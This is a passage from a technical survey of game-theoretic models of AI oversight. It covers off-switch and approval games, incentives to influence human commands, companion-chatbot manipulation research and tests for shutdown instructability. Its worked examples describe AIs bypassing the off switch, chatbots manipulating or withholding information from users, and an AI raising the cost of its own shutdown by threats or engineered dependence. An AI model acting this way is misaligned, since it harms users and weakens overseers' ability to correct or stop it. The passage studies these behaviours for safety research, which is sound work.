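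Subgame perfection rules out none of the equilibria in the approval game, because the two decisions depend on each other and no smaller part of the game can be solved first. Trembling-hand perfection is stricter. It requires each policy to remain a best response when the other players make rare mistakes. The bypass equilibrium also meets this requirement if the AI shuts itself down when the plan is bad. If the AI then asks by accident, equally often with good and bad plans, 60% of the requests concern bad plans, so the human should refuse requests. A modeller who expects the better equilibrium needs another reason to do so, such as an agreement between the two sides about what a request means.

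The approval game is a signalling game, in which a player's move can reveal what that player knows. In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, the human sent the signal.

### The partially observable off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber and colleagues, studies a game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. After making its observation, the AI can act, wait for the human or shut itself down. If it waits, the human uses their own observation to decide whether to let it act. The human is rational, both players receive the same payoff, and waiting does not itself reduce it.

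Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the two policies that together give the highest expected payoff. Such a pair is always an equilibrium because the two sides share the same payoff. But looking only at the best pair assumes that the two sides coordinate on it. In the approval example, this would mean assuming that they reach the equilibrium worth 4.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files with the AI's help. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

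| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, while the human keeps the same rule, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best possible. So even an AI that shares a rational human's goal sometimes bypasses the off switch.

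A fixed-policy overseer could have produced this result. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores the AI's policy. This human infers nothing from the AI's request and approves if the action is worthwhile on average given what they have seen. In the File Deletion Game, that human refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, as in the optimal pair. In the approval example, such a human would refuse every request, which leads to the bypass equilibrium.

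A human who ignores the AI is also much easier to model, because one can quickly work out the human's rule and then the AI's best response. Garber and colleagues prove that, without that assumption, deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

An AI that bypasses the switch only when this raises the human's payoff may still be a concern. Garber and colleagues point out in the version published in 2025 at AAAI, an AI conference, that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about.

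### More information can mean more waiting or less

If the human already knows everything relevant that the AI has seen, some optimal pair has the AI always wait. In the reverse case, where the AI knows everything relevant that the human has seen, some optimal pair has it never wait. Both results would hold even if the human ignored the AI, since the better-informed side can decide without help.

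Between these extremes, one might expect the AI to wait more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with another version of the file game, in which there are three operating systems and two types of code, all equally likely:

| Human's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. They refuse on 1 and approve on 2, and the AI waits with both types of code, so the payoff is 1. If the human can see the whole number, they also approve on 1.1, which is right for code B. But this rule blocks code A on 1.0, where it works, and allows it on 1.1, where it doesn't. The AI therefore runs code A at once and waits only with code B, which raises the payoff to 4/3.

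A human who ignores the AI would follow the same rule as the human in the optimal pair, both before and after learning the second digit. The result therefore depends on the overseer updating their rule when they learn more, but not on the overseer being strategic. If the modeller froze the earlier rule, "refuse on any version that starts with 1", the AI would keep waiting with both types of code.

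Giving the AI less information can also make it wait for the human's decision less often. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. The human knows their own skill, and approves if they are a novice and refuses if they are an expert. An AI that can count the bugs waits if there are few or some, and goes ahead if there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases, because going ahead is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 1.75. The human follows the same rule throughout, so modelling them as a fixed policy gives exactly the same result.

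Garber and colleagues also prove that better information for either side never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair. This result does need a human who takes the AI's policy into account. Consider three situations that the human may be able to tell apart, and two observations that the AI can make, all equally likely:

| Situation | AI observes A | AI observes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
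| 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who ignores the AI and can recognise only situation 3 will approve in situations 1 and 2, which are worth 0.25 on average. The AI then waits on A and shuts itself down on B, for a payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5. If the human learns to tell situation 1 from situation 2, they refuse in situation 2, which is worth −0.5 on average. The AI now does best by always waiting, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6, or about 0.33.

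A strategic human with the same extra information would lose nothing. They would know that the AI shuts itself down on B, so they would take a request to mean A, approve in situation 2 and keep the payoff of 0.5. A modeller who assumed that the human ignores the AI would conclude that better-informed overseers can do worse, and that an AI might help by keeping them less informed. That may be true of some real people, but the reason is that they fail to interpret requests.

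### Adding messages

Garber and colleagues add a round of free messages between the AI and the human before either acts. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human, and if the human can report everything, the AI never needs to wait for the human. Giving them more messages to choose from never lowers the best payoff, but it can make the AI wait for the human less often.

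Here is an adapted version of their example. The AI observes X, Y or Z, and the human observes one of four equally likely situations:

| Human observes | X (10% of cases) | Y (10%) | Z (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | −80 | −1 |
| 2 | −80 | +40 | −1 |
| 3 | −80 | −80 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +80 | +80 | +10 |

Without messages, the AI always waits and the human approves only in situation 4, for a payoff of 6. If the AI can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell the human whether it has seen X or Y, where a mistake would be very harmful. It has no message left for Z, so it acts alone when it sees Z. The payoff rises to 7.9, but the AI waits in only 20% of cases. With a third message, it can also report Z and always waits again, and the payoff rises to 8.3.

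(In the original example, the equivalent of the +1.5 is +1. That produces a tie, because an AI with two messages could then do equally well by always waiting and using one message for both X and Z. The slightly larger number breaks the tie.)

A model with a fixed overseer would not show this drop in waiting. If the human kept the rule "approve only in situation 4" and ignored the new messages, the AI would keep waiting every time. A modeller could instead write a rule for each message, but would first have to decide what the AI means by it, which is determined by the AI's policy.

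Cutting the human's messages can reduce waiting too. In the example Garber and colleagues use to prove this, an AI that receives no messages waits after only one of its five possible observations. It shuts itself down after the other four, so less waiting here doesn't mean the AI is escaping control. The human approves in two situations where the action would lose 9.6 on average across everything the AI might have seen. This is safe only because the AI has ruled out the dangerous cases. If the human ignored the AI, they would refuse every time and the payoff would be 0 instead of 1.

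### Private information on both sides, with costs

In Tong's oversight game, published in July 2026, the AI can go ahead or ask and the human can trust or oversee, as in the game of Overman and Bayati. Asking and overseeing both reduce payoffs. Unlike in Overman and Bayati's game, each side has private information. The AI knows the quality of its proposed action, and the human knows their own priorities. The model is a contextual bandit, meaning a series of decisions in which an action brings a payoff now but doesn't change the physical situation in the next round. Both sides do remember what they have learned.

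Here ω is the quality that the AI knows, and θ is the priorities that the human knows. The action's value, f(θ, ω), is its expected worth to the human, where the probability of each outcome depends on ω and its worth depends on θ. In the warehouse example, consider an operator who cares about safety. If the rack is damaged, the robot's grasp topples the stack 70% of the time, at −1,000, and drops the item 20% of the time, at −700, so it is worth −840 on average. If the rack is sound, the grasp is worth +430. For the other type of operator, halting the grasp is never better than allowing it.

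Tong's main theorem describes the best joint policy for a single round, when both sides understand what a request means. Such a policy consists of a set B of qualities about which the AI asks and a set C of human types who oversee. Compared with never asking, it gains

Δ(B, C) = Σ P(θ, ω) × [D_B(θ, ω) − c_ov] − c_ask × P(ω in B)

where the sum covers every ω in B and θ in C, c_ask and c_ov are the costs of asking and overseeing, and D_B is the improvement from the human's correction. The theorem says that the best policy is the pair of sets with the largest gain, and that neither side can do better by randomising. The subscript on D_B matters because the human chooses a correction after working out what a request implies, which depends on when the AI asks. If the AI asked about every grasp, a request would tell the operator nothing.

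A corollary covers the case in which the human can only allow the action or stop it, with two possible qualities and two possible types of human. The AI should ask only about hazardous actions, and only if the probability that the human is the type who would want to stop them exceeds

b* = c_ask / (−f − c_ov)

where f is the value of the hazardous action to that type. In the warehouse, this is 100/840, the 12% threshold given earlier. How often racks are damaged doesn't affect the threshold, because a request tells the operator that this one is.

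Suppose the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence of damage. If 30% of racks are damaged, the safety-minded operator expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so trusts the robot. When the robot knows the rack is damaged, it still goes ahead without asking, because asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the operator's decision. Tong shows that with this operator the robot asks only if the operator also believes more than about 34% of racks are damaged. If half of all operators are safety-minded, the joint policy would gain an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per grasp compared with going ahead without asking.

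Modelling the overseer as a fixed policy produces this failure directly, since Tong first sets the operator's rule from the operator's prior beliefs and then solves for the robot's best response. The model can also reproduce the corollary if the modeller writes the rule "a safety-minded operator halts the grasp whenever the robot asks". The robot will then ask only about damaged racks, and at the same 12% threshold. But a modeller who looked only at the average grasp, worth +49, would have no reason to write that rule. The general theorem needs more than one fixed rule, because the human's best correction depends on which cases the AI asks about.

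As in the approval example, the failure is an equilibrium. If the operator always trusts, the robot gains nothing by asking, and if the robot never asks, the operator loses nothing by always trusting.

Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from accidents. With a damaged rack, 90% of grasps end in a topple or a drop, which never happens with a sound rack, so the operator will usually discover the damage after one grasp. The robot could also ask even when it expects the operator to ignore the request this round. Tong assumes that the operator takes the request into account from the next round on. If each round's payoff counts for 90% as much as the previous round's, asking in every round beats never asking as long as the chance that the operator is safety-minded is above about 13%. Tong doesn't compare asking with letting the operator learn from accidents.

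If the operator were a chance node that trusted the robot after every request, asking would be pointless in every round. A modeller could give the node a memory, so that a request in one round makes a halt more likely in the next. But how much more likely depends on how much a request reveals. The operator learns that a rack is damaged from a single request if the robot asks only about damaged racks, but learns nothing from even a hundred requests if it asks about all of them.

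## Which kinds of influence over the human's commands does each model show?

An AI that obeys every command can still get its way by influencing which commands it receives. In the approval and file-deletion games, the AI had no reason to mislead the human, because both received the same payoff. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking does have a reason to mislead them. Whether a modeller notices this incentive depends on how they represent the user.

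### What an AI gains by changing a command

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call such a reason an instrumental control incentive and define a test for it. An AI has this incentive over a variable if it could gain utility by changing the variable through its own decision. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks can have this incentive over its users' opinions.

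To state the test exactly, write R for the AI's own utility, since U already stands for the human's. Let X be a variable such as the human's command, and let X_d be the value X would take if the AI chose d. R(X_d) is then the AI's utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the decision the AI really makes. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is a situation and an alternative decision d for which

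E[R(X_d)] ≠ E[R]

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the AI's utility, the incentive exists.

The definition requires the AI to be able to change the variable. An older definition required only that an agent would benefit from setting the variable at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under the older definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

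The incentive can exist only if the diagram has a directed path from the AI's decision through X to the AI's utility. If there is such a path, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. The full-length version of *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves this by building a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so choosing 1 yields a utility of 1 and choosing 0 yields 0. Other models with the same diagram may not have the incentive.

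The path criterion gives a yes or a no, so it doesn't show how large the gain is. It also doesn't separate manipulation from good service. A chatbot that keeps people talking by giving better answers also gains by changing their commands, and its diagram has the same path as a manipulative chatbot's.

Everitt and colleagues proved the criterion for diagrams with one agent making one decision. The shutdown problem already has two AI decisions, but assuming that the AI always obeys fixes the second. A human player is harder to handle because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their post, the definition involves a hypothetical change to the environment, and other agents may adapt their policies to it.

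They give an example in which the criterion fails to predict an agent's behaviour. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses an action and a "critic" immediately scores it. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to give scores that predict the reward that follows. The action also affects the state of the world, but no arrow runs from the state to the score, so under the criterion the actor has no incentive to control the state. Yet the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, so the actor behaves as if it wanted to control the state. A human who approves an AI's plans before seeing the results is in a similar position to the critic. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues still described extending these incentive concepts to several agents as future work.

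### One chatbot and four users

Suppose a chatbot earns 1 if the user continues a conversation and 0 if the user ends it, and it always obeys. Continuing is worth +1 or −2 to the user, with equal probability, and ending is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user, the user continues only when the conversation is worth +1. The chatbot's gain from manipulation depends on who the user is:

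| User | Continues without manipulation | Continues with manipulation | Chatbot's gain from manipulating | User's expected utility with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fixed policy | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| Rational and knows the conversation's worth | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Can be manipulated, but foresees it | 50% | 0% | −0.5 | 0 |

In the exogenous case, the commands might come from someone who knows what the conversation is worth but can't see the chatbot's messages. No arrow runs from the chatbot's decision to the command, so the chatbot has no way to influence the command and no incentive to do so. If real users do read the messages, this model leaves out manipulation entirely.

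The fixed-policy user continues 90% of the time when manipulated, whether the conversation is good or bad. Manipulation raises the chatbot's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9, so the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on the command. The user's expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.9 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.45. This model clearly shows action-level influence, but the user keeps coming back despite the loss. A modeller could add an earlier choice about whether to open the chat, but if that choice also follows a fixed rule, the chatbot's reputation won't affect it.

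The rational user knows what the conversation is worth, and nothing the chatbot writes can change it. The diagram may still contain an arrow from the chatbot's decision to the command, but the user's best response is to ignore the manipulation, so the gain is 0. The model with an exogenous user gives the same figures because the chatbot has no way to influence that user. With a rational user, the chatbot can attempt manipulation, but the modeller has assumed that it never works, so the model can't show how vulnerable people are.

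The last user knows that they can be manipulated once a conversation is under way. Their strategic choice is whether to start one. Starting a conversation with a manipulative chatbot is worth −0.45 to the user and not starting is worth 0, so the user stays away. The chatbot gets 0, but it could have had 0.5 if it were known not to manipulate users. This is policy-level influence because the chatbot's known policy determines whether the user starts a conversation, and here it works against the chatbot.

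As in the earlier example with teasers, this doesn't make the chatbot honest, because manipulating a trusting user still earns 0.9 instead of 0.5. The user therefore stays away in every equilibrium. The chatbot's developer would do better if it could commit to a policy in advance and prove it to users. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) shows how causal diagrams can represent such a commitment, which can give an agent a strategic advantage.

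Commitment doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose the developer proves that its chatbot manipulates users in exactly half of conversations, chosen at random. Starting a conversation is then worth (0.5 − 0.45)/2 = 0.025 to the user, so the user starts, and the chatbot gets 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it promised never to manipulate anyone. Users' ability to walk away limits manipulation, but in this example they will accept it in up to slightly over half of conversations.

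### Evidence from companion apps

Some commercial chatbots behave much like the one in the example. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. A language model held 200 short conversations with each app and ended each one by saying goodbye. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

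In a later experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a similar bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, compared with 3.6 for those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Four other tactics, including guilt and pretending to grab the user's arm, also kept people longer. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In a sample of people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

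This resembles the fixed-policy user, in that a certain message makes continuing more likely. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues looked for signs that people would change their general behaviour. They showed 1,137 people a single exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the arm-grabbing and 70 after "I exist solely for you". It was 43 after the hint of one more thing to say, not significantly different from the neutral farewell.

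So the user who foresees manipulation and stays away may be a fair model of how people respond to clinginess and mock force. The fixed-policy user seems a better model of how they respond to the hint, at least in the short run. The hint produced the largest increase in messages and no measurable increase in people wanting to leave, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. But people were stating their intentions about an imaginary app, and neither experiment followed anyone through repeated goodbyes. People may well stop responding to the hint once it has repeatedly led to nothing.

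### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A chatbot paid a flat fee gains nothing by changing the user's command, but it may still confuse the user into giving the wrong one. So to rule out harm, we have to look at what happens as well as what the AI would gain. Carey and Everitt do this for the shutdown problem with three conditions, which they say are easier to test than conditions on an AI's intentions. As before, H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the AI has shut down, and U is the human's utility. The human observes o before giving a command, and would get utility U(S=0) if the AI were shut down.

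- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down if told to, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the AI proceed is worse on average than shutting it down. That is, if E[U | o] < E[U(S=0) | o], then H = 0.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than the neutral level, or E[U(S=0)] ≥ 0.

The "do" in the first condition means somebody sets the command to "shut down" from outside, whatever the human would have said. This matters because an AI that talks every user out of leaving never receives a request to shut down, so we can't tell from its logs whether it would obey one.

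Carey and Everitt call an AI policy shutdown instructable if it meets all three conditions, and they prove that any such policy is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any situation the human might observe. If letting the AI proceed is at least as good as shutting it down, the human does at least as well as under shutdown.
2. If letting it proceed would be worse, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient AI shuts down. The human then gets what shutdown gives.
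3. The human therefore does at least as well as under shutdown in every situation, and so also on average: E[U] ≥ E[U(S=0)].
4. By caution, E[U(S=0)] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

In the chatbot example, a chatbot that leaves the user alone meets all three conditions, and the user's expected utility is 0.5. The manipulative chatbot facing a fixed-policy user is obedient. It is also cautious, because ending the conversation does the user no harm. But the user lets 90% of the bad conversations continue, so the vigilance condition fails, and the user's expected utility is −0.45.

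Whether the human is vigilant depends partly on the AI's policy, even though the human in this model is a chance node with a fixed function. The expected utilities in the vigilance condition depend on what the AI actually does, including after the command. Suppose a second chatbot writes the same messages as the first but, once the user says "continue", signs them up for a subscription that lowers their utility by 3. The user sees the same things and follows the same rule with both chatbots, but is vigilant only with the first, because with the second a good conversation is worth 1 − 3 = −2.

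Carey and Everitt require the AI to "ensure vigilance", which means choosing a policy for which the human's given rule is good enough. They describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of an AI and a particular human, so an AI that is shutdown instructable with an attentive engineer may not be with a tired one.

If the human were instead a player who knew the AI's policy, they would adjust their commands to it. If commands matter only by affecting whether the AI stops, a best response to an obedient AI is always vigilant, because the human would be worse off letting a harmful AI proceed. But a vigilant policy isn't always a best response, since a human who always asks for shutdown is vigilant but may give up much of the benefit of letting the AI continue.

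Vigilance is hard to check. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm in which the AI pursues whatever reward it has, subject to the three conditions. They admit that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and that a designer who knew that utility could simply tell the AI to maximise it. They hope designers can approximate vigilance by other means, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or training the AI to explain its plan's consequences.

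### What if the human had wanted something else?

An AI might serve someone well only because its goals happen to match theirs. One can test whether the human is really in control by asking what would happen if they changed their mind. Carey and Everitt formalise this idea as non-obstruction. The modeller lists some changes to the human's utility function, each paired with a change in how the human gives commands. The AI's policy is non-obstructive if, after each pair of changes, the human still does at least as well as they would by shutting the AI down.

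Because the human is a chance node, the function that determines their commands doesn't depend on U, and changing their values doesn't change their commands. The modeller therefore has to specify both the values and the command rule in each pair. Suppose the user in the chatbot example comes to dislike even the good conversations, which are now worth −1. The chatbot obeys the user and doesn't manipulate them. If the modeller changes only the values, the user keeps continuing those conversations and gets −0.5 on average. Shutdown would give 0, so the chatbot counts as obstructive. If the modeller also changes the user's rule to "always end", the user gets 0 and the chatbot passes, even though it behaves the same way in both cases.

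Carey and Everitt deal with this by considering only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before the change. That excludes the user with new values and an old habit. They then prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all such changes. To show that non-obstruction requires both conditions, they take any possible lapse, however rare, and construct values under which it is arbitrarily bad. This is why their conditions must hold with certainty.

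If the human were modelled as a player, the modeller could change U and solve the game again instead of pairing the changes by hand. However, the modeller would have to assume that the human can work out a best response.

Non-obstruction can also fail for an AI that seems to do everything right. In the original chatbot example, manipulation reverses the user's command, so a chatbot that manipulated every user and then disobeyed would end exactly the conversations that users don't value. Users would do as well as with an honest, obedient chatbot. But if a user came to care only about being obeyed and gave commands as before, they would get −1 by Carey and Everitt's calculation, compared with 0 from shutdown.

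### Can an AI manipulate a rational player?

The rational user in the chatbot example was immune to manipulation, but not all rational players are. Some definitions of manipulation nearly rule out manipulating a rational player. For example, *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, defines manipulation as covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation, and a perfectly rational player's deliberation never goes wrong. But its list of manipulative strategies also includes concealing facts and creating information asymmetry, which work on rational people.

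The rational user was safe from the chatbot's influence because they knew how valuable the conversation was and the chatbot couldn't change how hard it was to leave. If either assumption fails, the chatbot can benefit from influencing them.

Suppose first that only the chatbot can tell good conversations from bad ones, and that it recommends which ones to continue. If it recommends all the good ones and none of the bad, the user continues half the time and gets 0.5. If it also recommends 40% of the bad ones, it recommends 70% of conversations, and a recommended conversation gives the user (0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2)/0.7, or about 0.14, on average. That is positive, so a rational user who knows all this will still follow every recommendation. The chatbot then gets 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the user gets 0.1 instead of 0.5.

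If the chatbot recommended everything, users would end every conversation, as they did with constant teasers. So the trick works only if something outside the conversation, such as third-party testing, assures users that the chatbot sticks to its 40%.

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This seems too strong for withheld information. They define vigilance relative to the information the human has, and given that information, the human is right to follow the recommendation. The selective chatbot therefore meets all three conditions, although a fully informed user would have ended 20% of all conversations that this user continues. The remaining guarantee is that withholding information can't bring the human's expected utility below zero.

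A threat works by making it worse for the user to say "stop". *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI systems that influence one another, notes that even an agent without feelings has things to lose, such as its tools or the completion of its task. Suppose the chatbot encrypts the user's photographs with a key that will be deleted if anyone shuts the chatbot down, and that losing the photographs is worth −3. A rational user will continue even a bad conversation, because its value of −2 is better than −3.

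A spoken threat would be weaker than the lost key, which requires no later decision by the chatbot. If a chatbot only threatened to delete the photographs when the user left, it would gain nothing by deleting them, and a user who realized this would leave anyway. An ability to commit itself in advance can make the spoken threat credible, so the ability that helped the honest chatbot win back its users would also help a threatening one.

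A chatbot can make leaving it harmful without doing anything hostile. It might take over a person's bookkeeping until nobody else understands the accounts, so that suddenly shutting it down would also leave them with a utility of −3. Carey and Everitt mention a system running an electricity network, which might be dangerous to switch off directly. In both the bookkeeping and the photograph cases, the AI would obey a shutdown request, and the human is vigilant because proceeding really is better than stopping. Only the caution condition rules these cases out. Non-obstruction allows them because it compares the human's outcome only with shutdown, and −0.5 is better than −3.

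| What the chatbot does to a rational user | Continues | User's expected utility | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly which conversations are good | 50% | 0.5 | None |
| Also recommends 40% of bad conversations | 70% | 0.1 | None |
| Makes shutdown cost 3, by a threat or by dependence | 100% | −0.5 | Caution |

A user who foresaw the threat or the dependence would refuse to start, as in the earlier example, since 0 is better than −0.5. The same user would still start using the selective chatbot, because 0.1 is better than 0. So withholding information is the only one of these tactics that works even on someone who foresees it. Foresight also protects people from dependence only if they choose at some point whether to become dependent, and few people ever decide to become unable to do their own accounts.

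The rational-player model omits other forms of influence. A player's utility function is part of the game's description, so the AI can't change what the player wants. Carey and Everitt note that their own conditions also allow an AI to influence the human's moods, preferences or commands about things other than shutdown. Their example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

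A chance-node model can represent some of this if the modeller adds a variable for the user's mood or tastes, which the AI affects and which in turn affects the command. The modeller must then decide whether U should be based on the user's original tastes or the ones the AI gave them. If a chatbot gradually makes someone fond of flattery, an evening of flattery is a loss according to their original tastes and a gain according to their new ones.

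## How can one tell whether an overseer's policy depends on the AI's policy?

An experimenter can test whether an overseer's policy is fixed by changing how the AI behaves, or what the commands do, and seeing whether the policy changes.

Counting commands isn't enough, because action-level influence can change the commands without changing the overseer's policy. If an operator presses a stop button whenever a warning light comes on, an AI that sets off the light twice as often will get twice as many presses under the same policy.

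### Drawing the rules as well as the events

The mechanised graphs of Hammond and colleagues have two layers. The lower layer is the ordinary influence diagram. The upper layer has one node for each node below it, representing a rule: the probabilities for a chance node, the policy for a decision node, or the formula that turns outcomes into utility for a utility node. An arrow runs from each rule to the variable it governs, and arrows between rules show which rules depend on which others.

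Suppose an AI decides how to run a machine, and its decision affects both a warning light and the damage the machine may do. The operator sees the light and either presses the stop button or doesn't. The button's wiring determines whether a press stops the machine, and the operator's utility depends on the damage.

If the operator's policy is fixed, no arrow enters it, but the AI's policy still has incoming arrows because its best choice depends on how the operator responds, how the button is wired and what the AI is trying to achieve. The lower layer still has a path from the AI's action through the light to the operator's command.

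If the operator is a strategic overseer, the operator's rule has incoming arrows from the operator's utility and from the wiring. It also has one from the AI's policy if the light gives only a rough idea of what the AI is doing, because the operator then has to know how the AI behaves to interpret the light. By the strategic relevance test, that arrow is absent if the operator can see everything relevant. Arrows running both ways between the AI's policy and the operator's rule form a loop, which is allowed in the upper layer.

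Some arrows are missing even between two strategic players. In the job-market game, no arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's policy, because a worker who knows the hiring rule doesn't need to know why the firm adopted it. Likewise, an AI that knows exactly when the operator will press the button can ignore the operator's reasons.

Hammond and colleagues attach to each policy a rationality relation, which describes how the agent chooses that policy. The agent may pick a best response or settle for anything good enough, so an arrow between policies doesn't have to mean that anyone is behaving rationally.

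### Testing a shutdown button

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

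The paper turns this definition into a procedure that changes one rule at a time and holds the others fixed. An example with invented numbers shows how it might work on the operator. At present, whenever the light is on, the machine will do 10 units of damage unless it stops. Each press means a loss of 1 unit for the operator, because the company requires an incident report. The operator presses whenever the light comes on.

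1. Disconnect the button and tell the operator. A press now costs 1 and achieves nothing, so an operator who was trying to stop the machine will give up pressing. An operator who presses out of habit will carry on. If the pressing rule changes, it depends on the wiring.
2. Make the damage the same whether or not the machine stops, and tell the operator. Then see whether the operator still responds to changes in the wiring. If not, stopping the machine was only a means of preventing damage. An operator who does still respond values the stops themselves, perhaps because the company pays a bonus for each one.
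3. Disconnect the button again and vary the amount of damage. An operator who presses to prevent damage will now ignore the amount, since pressing can't reduce it. An operator who hits the button in anger may still hit it more when the damage is worse. That is a reaction to the damage, and the procedure doesn't count it as a decision.
4. Restore the button and change the AI's policy, so that the light also comes on during harmless work. If a proportion p of the warnings are genuine, pressing is worth 10p − 1, and the operator should press only if p is above 10%. An operator who learns that only 5% are genuine should stop pressing.

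The first three steps show whether the operator is a player, and the fourth shows whether the operator's rule depends on the AI's policy. The answers can differ. The human in the off-switch game is a player whose best rule is the same for every AI. Someone who presses from habit, and would keep pressing a dead button, is not a player, but their rule could still depend on the AI's policy because they might gradually stop noticing a light that comes on all day.

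The size of the change matters too. If the AI's new policy made half of the warnings genuine, pressing would still be worth 4, and a perfectly rational operator would act as before. An experimenter who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the operator's rule didn't depend on the AI.

The first step has a similar weakness. An operator with a dead button might still press it if doing so had no downside. Reversing the wiring, so that the machine stopped unless somebody pressed the button, would reveal more. *Discovering Agents* partly deals with such ties by assuming that an agent always ranks equally good policies in the same order when choosing between them.

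### What the test assumes about people

*Discovering Agents* proves that its procedure recovers the right diagram under several assumptions. Among other things, it assumes that agents choose best responses everywhere, as subgame perfection requires, and that they know about each change before they choose their policies.

Real operators may fail either condition. An operator who hasn't read the email saying that the button no longer works will keep pressing it, as will one who has read the email but presses out of habit. The test would classify both as chance nodes, although the first would change behaviour once told about the button. The experimenter therefore has to check separately what the operator knows.

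People can also learn about a change through experience. For an agent that learns this way, *Discovering Agents* suggests making the change in every round and measuring behaviour only after it has settled. That is practical for a mouse looking for cheese, but an operator may face one real emergency in ten years, which isn't enough to learn from, and may behave differently in drills.

An operator might also follow a strict rule to influence the AI. Suppose the operator shuts the AI down after every minor violation, even though each shutdown does more harm than the violation, because an AI that expects this will avoid violations. The individual shutdowns aren't best responses, but the rule may be sensible. *Discovering Agents* excludes this kind of strategy by assumption and doesn't determine which agents would learn to use it.

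The procedure fails to distinguish two agents who want exactly the same thing. Applied to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it attributes all the decisions to one agent. It would make the same mistake in an off-switch game where the AI and the human share a payoff. *Discovering Agents* maintains that the arrows between rules are still correct in such cases, and that the mistake is in how the decisions are assigned to agents.

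The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller left the damage out of the operator's diagram, "the machine stops" would look like the operator's final goal.

### A recommender that seemed to leave its users alone

The same paper shows how a missing arrow between rules can make a system look safer than it is. A recommender rewarded for clicks may push its users towards extreme opinions if people with extreme opinions are easier to predict and so easier to please. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the opinions users held before the system had shown them anything.

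In the diagram, the recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks. The path criterion therefore implies that the system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

*Discovering Agents*, which Everitt also co-wrote, considers where the rule for predicting clicks comes from. Engineers would commonly fit it to records of past users' clicks. But those users had already seen recommendations, and their clicks partly reflect how the recommendations had changed them.

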